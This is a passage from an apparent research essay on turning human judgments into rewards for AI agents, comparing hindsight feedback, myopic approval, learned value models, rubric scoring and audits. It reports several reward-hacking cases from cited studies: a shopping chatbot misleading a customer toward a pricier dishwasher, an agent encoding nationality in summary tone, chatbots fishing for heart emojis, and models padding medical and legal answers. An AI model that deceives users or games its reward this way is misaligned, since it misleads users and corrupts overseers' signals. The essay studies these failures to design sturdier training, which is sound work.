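Farquhar and colleagues disagree with using hindsight to remedy flattery. They object that feedback based on results gives the agent a reason to manipulate those results over several steps, as it did when a frozen copy of the agent completed the loan decisions. Because flattery is a single-step hack, they would strengthen the judge instead.

The two teams tested different dangers:

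| | Shopping advice | Loan applications with a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the result measured | Whether the product met the customer's requirement | A flawed reward that favoured using nationality |
| How the agent could cheat | By misleading the customer | By hiding nationality in the tone of its summary |
| Who judged the result | A simulated customer | Nobody, because the reward itself served as approval |
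| Effect of using results | Much less deception | Hacking returned |

The shopping experiment provides little evidence about multi-step hacks, because the customer wants to know whether a television has 8K resolution, and the chatbot can't alter the television. The loan experiment doesn't show how a person would respond to simulated results, because the agent's reward came directly from the frozen copy's decision, without anyone judging whether that decision was fair.

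Liang and colleagues argue that their simulated results are safe because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't make the simulator's mistakes worse. Their tests with a much weaker simulator, the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, support this. True utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71.

But the argument covers only what happens after a given purchase. The chatbot still influences which product the customer buys, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, learned that the racks were adjustable, and so had no reason to complain.

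Developers can make the results depend on what the agent does and not on how the agent describes it. When the chatbot recommends a television, for example, the simulator needs only the product number. The results can't usefully be fully independent of the agent's output, because every step would then get the same score. The judge could also see results for the products that the chatbot didn't recommend, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher.

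A study plan is harder because the text is the action. Someone other than the agent could enter the study's size, length and recruitment method in a standard form, and the simulator could use only that form, so persuasive writing would not affect the simulated result. A similar form for loans, with only income, expenses and other permitted facts, would have removed the tone that revealed the applicant's nationality.

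This would deal with most of the problem Liang and colleagues describe, but only part of the one that worries Farquhar and colleagues. An accurate simulator would predict that vague replication criteria make a finding more likely to be confirmed, and a judge who saw only that the finding held up would reward the use of vague criteria. The developers could set the simulator to apply strict criteria instead, but only if they already knew that vague criteria were a problem. MONA doesn't require that knowledge.

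Such simulated results could therefore satisfy both teams when the result is the goal itself. The teams still disagree about using a result that is only a proxy for the goal, and neither has tested a setting where both the judge can be misled and the result can be gamed.

Hindsight also has to cover enough of the future. Liang and colleagues prove that an idealised judge's ratings approach the ideal as the judge sees more future steps, with a maximum error of γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of the reward at each step, where N is the number of future steps the judge sees and γ is the discount. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total reward can't exceed 10. Ten steps of hindsight leave an error of up to 3.1, and 50 steps leave one of up to about 0.05. A scientist who sees a simulation of the recruitment but not of the replication gains very little. Judges who see only one simulated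 result may also fall into outcome bias, so it would be better to show them several.

### Learned value models under the same pressure

Nobody can flatter a learned value model, but training finds its errors too. They tend to be largest where it has seen few results.

Suppose a value model estimates the chance of success for each of 100 plans from four past attempts, and every plan's true chance is 50%. At least one plan will almost certainly have succeeded all four times. The model will rate that plan at 100%, and the agent will learn to choose it. With 100 attempts per plan, the highest estimate would be only a little over 60%. Real value models share information between similar plans, which reduces this error, but an agent in training can move to plans unlike any the model has data on.

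The second weakness is a measured outcome that stands in poorly for the goal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a model that Meta trained to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a chatbot's reply. The team checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained to win hearts. Its average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users gave hearts. (Averaging over many replies removes most of the luck, so this figure isn't comparable with an expert's correlation on single cases.)

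The team then used the model's predictions as part of the reward. In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and its tone became bubblier. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, chatbots began adding endings like "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often give a heart as they end a conversation.

The value model correctly predicted that these replies would receive hearts, but hearts are a weak measure of whether a reply was useful. Users gave them to about 0.1% of replies and seldom to refusals, even correct ones. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had only 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Because a heart is a quick human judgment, people's short-sightedness and the model's narrow target both contributed to the failure.

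A reward can also become unrelated to its goal. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal reasoning earned more and more reward while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the correlation between reward and accuracy stayed near zero.

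An agent can query a value model millions of times, whereas a scientist might score a few thousand plans, so the agent has many more chances to find the value model's errors than the scientist's. Human scoring loses this advantage if developers save time by fitting a model to the scientist's scores. As Heath points out, a learned approver is itself a proxy that an agent can exploit, and it adds its own mistakes to those of the people it imitates.

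New results can correct a value model, a protection that approval lacks. If the model overrates very large studies, the agent will propose them, some will fail, and the next version of the model will rate them lower. But the nutrition agent could draft thousands of oversized studies before the first failed replication arrives. And if the measured outcome is the problem, new results make the problem worse, since each heart on a cheerful goodbye trains the model to predict more hearts for cheerful goodbyes.

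## How should human judgments be turned into a reward?

A model trained on approval will learn to exploit any approver's weak points, but developers can choose what to ask approvers and how to combine their answers. Research on expert judgment suggests that people should rate the parts of a step separately and that a fixed rule should combine the ratings, and experiments with language models support half of this advice.

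### Checklists as rewards

Dawes thought that experts' real skill is knowing what to look for. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider no more moves than lesser experts, but they know which ones to look at.

AI developers split judgments into parts with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A second model then judged the answers, and the researchers compared two ways of turning its judgments into a reward:

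- With a weighted sum, the judge checks each criterion separately. The reward is (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ)/(w₁ + … + wₖ), where c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.
- With an overall score, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

Training on the overall score improved results on HealthBench by up to 31% over training on ratings from a judge with no rubric, which supports asking about components. But some of the gain came from the expert answers that the rubric writer could see. In a smaller experiment, models scored 24% with no rubric, 32% with rubrics written without those answers, and 36% with rubrics written from them.

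The weighted sum did slightly worse than the overall score, the opposite of what we would expect from Meehl's research. The two comparisons aren't quite the same, though, because Meehl's clinicians combined the facts without a checklist.

### Why the overall score sometimes wins

Several teams have since repeated the comparison. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about the heart. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, trained a general medical model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the criteria the same and changed only how the reward combined them. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, tested which method agreed better with retail workers' preferences between pieces of shopping text, without training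 a model.

| Experiment | Measure | Sum of separate ratings | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Accuracy on heart questions | 0.396 | 0.412 |
| Heo and colleagues | Score on hard health questions | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Heo and colleagues | The same, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Detailed criteria met | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Appropriateness of the answer | 26.0 | 36.7 |
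| *EcomWriteBench* (equal weights) | Agreement with people | 82.5% | 78.5% |

The sum was clearly better only on the unadjusted health questions and in the test without training, which is most like Meehl's comparisons. An agent in training can learn which points are easiest to collect, whereas a student's grades don't change when an admissions committee adds them up.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how this happens. Before training, the researchers edited a model's medical answers and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation subtracted only 0.9. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the criteria that physicians had written for that case. The model's score on such criteria, which test whether an answer gets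 the main decision right, fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0. Length alone didn't cause the drop, since a version with 42% shorter answers scored 27.1.

Suppose a rubric for study plans has ten criteria worth 0.1 each. An agent that leaves out the control group loses 0.1, but it can gain 0.2 by adding a timeline and a statement about data sharing.

One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when the plan meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria and the agent meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns on average 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the group's weight. Once the agent meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third earns 81%. Grouping the medical criteria without rewriting them raised the score for appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, close to the 36.7 for the overall score.

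Even the best of these rules recovered less than 40% of the loss, so combining criteria differently isn't a full solution. The loss also varied by subject, and in creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with a weighted sum.

An overall score isn't always the best choice either. Ahmadi and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.502 with a rule that kept criteria separate, gave partial credit and added a bonus for doing well on long rubrics. They didn't adjust for answer length, so some of this gain could come from padding. Heo and colleagues found that models trained on the weighted sum came to write padded answers, twice as long as the others.

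### How equal are equal weights?

The exact weights in a rubric seem to matter little, as Dawes would have expected. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trained agents to act safely, one fixed set of weights matched or beat weights that the judge chose for each case.

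*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) objects that equal weights let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one, and that overlapping criteria reward the same quality twice. The first problem mostly disappears if scientists rate four broad components instead of thirty details. Criteria can still overlap, though, so a form shouldn't include both sample size and statistical power, which largely depends on sample size.

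Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If raters' scores for good and bad plans typically differ by three points on size but only one on recruitment, size has three times the influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found such differences in a model judge's scores and tried rescaling them to give every criterion the same influence. In one test, this reduced the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the rescaling magnified noise in criteria that the judge could barely assess. Capping the difference that any one criterion could make worked better.

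Human raters could score every component on the same short scale, with a written description of each point. A component should come off the form if raters can't use it to tell plans apart. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between people and model judges rose by about 20 percentage points when they chose between two grades instead of three, although they are also more likely to agree by chance with only two grades.

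Raters should also score each component separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites long-standing evidence of halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. If a large sample also raises the rating of the recruitment plan, the ratings share an error that won't cancel when they are added.

### A reward model is a model of the judge

A reward model fitted to people's ratings is what psychologists call a model of the judge. It removes the raters' inconsistency but keeps the errors they share.

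*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. The same equation describes the score from a reward model trained on many human ratings, but with much less noise.

A reward model also makes mistakes that Dawes's formulas couldn't. The formulas used a few cues that experts had chosen, whereas a reward model takes the whole plan as input and may learn to reward a confident tone. Its score for a plan unlike anything in its training data is also a guess.

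*EcomWriteBench* offers a more transparent alternative. It used model judges to rate texts on up to 37 abilities, then weighted the ratings to fit people's preferences. Agreement with those preferences rose from 82.5% with equal weights to 89.0% with fitted weights. Negative weights weren't allowed, so a chance pattern in the data couldn't make a higher rating lower a text's score. But the test used only pairs on which all the annotators agreed, and it measured how well the formula matched people's preferences, not whether those preferences were right.

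A model of the nutrition scientists' judgments could similarly predict each component rating, and a formula could add the ratings up. Developers could then check the model against new human ratings one component at a time. The model would mainly save money, because Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing experts with models of their judgments raised validity by only about 0.02.

### Where should approvers spend more effort?

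Adding raters helps most on steps where they disagree most. Suppose raters' random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on half of the steps and 0.3 on the other half. With two raters per step, the average error variance is (0.01/2 + 0.09/2)/2 = 0.025. With one rater on the low-error steps and three on the high-error steps, it is (0.01 + 0.09/3)/2 = 0.020, or 20% less for the same number of ratings.

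That gain is modest, and training already averages out much of the random error. Extra effort helps more when it uncovers mistakes that the usual raters share, for example by having a statistician review plans that only nutrition scientists have seen.

Some systems leave doubtful cases out of training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using two model judges, giving more weight to the more confident one, and dropping an answer when they disagree too much. With human raters, this could discard the most useful judgments. For example, two scientists might disagree because only one of them knows that the recruitment clinic has closed and so gives a low score. Asking both for their reasons would be better.

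Giving experts more time to judge doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared the trained model's plan with the original model's, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time.

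All three experts agreed on only 33 of the goals, choosing the trained model for 31 and the original for two. If each expert had picked the trained model at random 70% of the time, we would expect about 37 unanimous choices (0.7³ = 34% for the trained model and 0.3³ = 3% for the original). The experts therefore generally preferred the trained model but showed little sign of agreeing on which goals were exceptions. Tied scores could hide some agreement, because they make unanimous choices rarer.

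AI critics might help human raters find flaws, but the gains measured in the two studies below were for AI judges. Goel and colleagues found their grading model too lenient until they told it to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. This instruction also brought its scores closer to those of stronger models. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made AI judges of every size better at recognising the answer practitioners had approved, and that the smallest models gained the most.

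If people respond similarly, a critic's list of weaknesses would help a scientist most when they are judging work outside their own specialty. The critic should not recommend a score, because that could sway the scientist, as recommendations swayed bail judges. It should also be a different model from the agent, because the same model might miss the weaknesses that the agent missed.

### Should outcomes decide the weights?

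Research on prediction recommends fitting weights to outcomes when there are enough of them, but the safety argument for foresight approval is to keep outcomes out of the reward. Developers can choose how far to let outcomes in:

| Use of outcomes | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None, with equal weights | Works before any results exist | Nobody notices a component that counts in the wrong direction |
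| Weights fitted once to earlier projects run by people | Better weights if there are enough projects | The weights copy flaws in how people measured success |
| Only to audit approvers | Can expose useless ratings | The audit may favour approvers who predict a flawed measure |

The best evidence for fitting weights comes from software. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to score unfinished attempts to fix programs on criteria such as whether the agent had found the relevant code. When a language model suggested the weights for these criteria, the judge picked the more successful of two attempts 66% of the time. With weights fitted to the test results of past attempts, it was right 73% of the time on 3,410 new pairs.

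They then trained an agent on the judge's scores for unfinished attempts, without running tests during training. It solved 51.6% of new problems and used about half as much text in training as an agent trained on the test results of complete attempts, which solved 49.7%. The judge and the tests agreed on only 60–65% of pairs during training, so fairly inaccurate step scores were enough to match training on test results here.

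A nutrition institute would have far fewer results. Dawes's rule is 15 to 20 cases per cue, so the institute would need 60 to 80 finished studies before it could expect fitted weights for four components to outperform equal weights.

Fitting the weights only to studies from before the agent existed prevents the agent from influencing the results used to set them, but it doesn't correct a bad measure of success. If earlier teams with vague replication criteria had more findings confirmed, the best-fitting weight for strict criteria would be negative. Even if the developers ruled out negative weights, that weight would fall to zero, and the agent would lose no reward by writing vague criteria. Refitting the weights on the agent's own studies would be worse, because each trick that succeeded could increase the reward for repeating it.

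Using outcomes only for audits keeps them out of individual scores, but they can still affect the reward by influencing who is chosen as an approver. For example, a scientist who overlooks vague criteria will predict confirmed findings better than one who penalizes them. Auditors therefore need to check both whether and how each finding was confirmed.

Audits also need many results, because small audits can detect only very bad approvers. A correlation of 0.3 between ratings and success has a 95% confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.66 with 20 studies, and 0.17 to 0.42 with 200.

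Developers can run other audits without waiting for outcomes. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers as the training judge, and records how often the training judge gives credit when the stronger one does not. Goel and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that after about 120 steps, their grader's scores kept rising but a stronger model's scores no longer rose with them, so they used the version from step 100.

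A second judge with the same rubric can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a rubric preferred a trained medical model's answers on 86% of prompts, while judges without one preferred the original model's answers on 78%. To catch such problems in study plans, scientists who have never seen the rating form could periodically compare whole plans from before and after training.

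### A design for the nutrition agent

Equal weights with an audit suit the nutrition agent best, because results are scarce and the measure of success is easy to game. Goel and colleagues trained their research planner in much the same way, rewarding the share of equally weighted rubric items that a plan met, with a 750-word limit. Experts found its plans sounder but less feasible and less clear, and nobody carried the plans out. Feasibility should therefore be a separate item on the form.

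The nutrition agent could submit short plans that include the replication criteria, and the institute could score them as follows:

1. Three scientists independently rate each plan from 0 to 4 on its sample size, control group, recruitment and replication criteria. Written descriptions define each point on the scale, and higher ratings for the criteria mean stricter ones.
2. A formula averages the three ratings for each component, adds the four averages and divides by 16.
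3. If a scientist documents a fact that makes the study impossible, such as a closed clinic, and a colleague confirms it, the plan scores 0. Good ratings elsewhere can't make up for it.

Suppose the average ratings for a large study are 4, 3, 2 and 3, which gives a reward of 12/16 = 0.75. If the agent makes the criteria vague and their rating drops from 3 to 1, the reward falls to 0.63. If nobody notices the change, the reward stays at 0.75, so the agent still gains nothing.

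The table shows how accurate this could be under some plausible assumptions. I assume that a single scientist's rating of a component has a reliability of 0.3. I also assume that the average rating from an unlimited number of scientists would have a validity of 0.35 for each component, and that the averages for different components would correlate at 0.2. Finally, I assume that scientists' individual errors are independent across components.

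| Ratings | Validity | Chance of picking the better of two plans |
|---|---|---|
| One component, one scientist | 0.19 | 56% |
| Four components, one scientist | 0.35 | 61% |
| Four components, three scientists | 0.45 | 65% |
| Four components, unlimited scientists | 0.55 | 69% |

Halo effects would reduce the gain from using four components, and the scores would probably become less valid as the agent learned to write plans that score well.

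If each rating took 45 minutes, as in Goel and colleagues' study, 400 plans would take 900 hours. The institute could then fit a model to the component ratings and use it to score most of the later plans. Scientists would still rate a random sample, along with any plan unlike those in the model's training data. Heath got poor results from a learned approver in a much simpler setting, so the institute should test the model before using it in place of scientists' ratings.

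For the audit, the scientists would rate the original plans of 60 studies that people had finished, without seeing the results or the researchers' names. If the total score correlated at 0.45 with success, the confidence interval would run from 0.22 to 0.63. That would be good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, at least for the kinds of study that people chose to finish.

The audit would provide much weaker evidence about each component. A component's correlation of 0.26 would have an interval from about 0.01 to 0.48, so the institute should keep equal weights unless a component's correlation is clearly in the wrong direction. If stricter replication criteria were associated with fewer confirmed findings, the institute should first check how the earlier teams had confirmed their findings.
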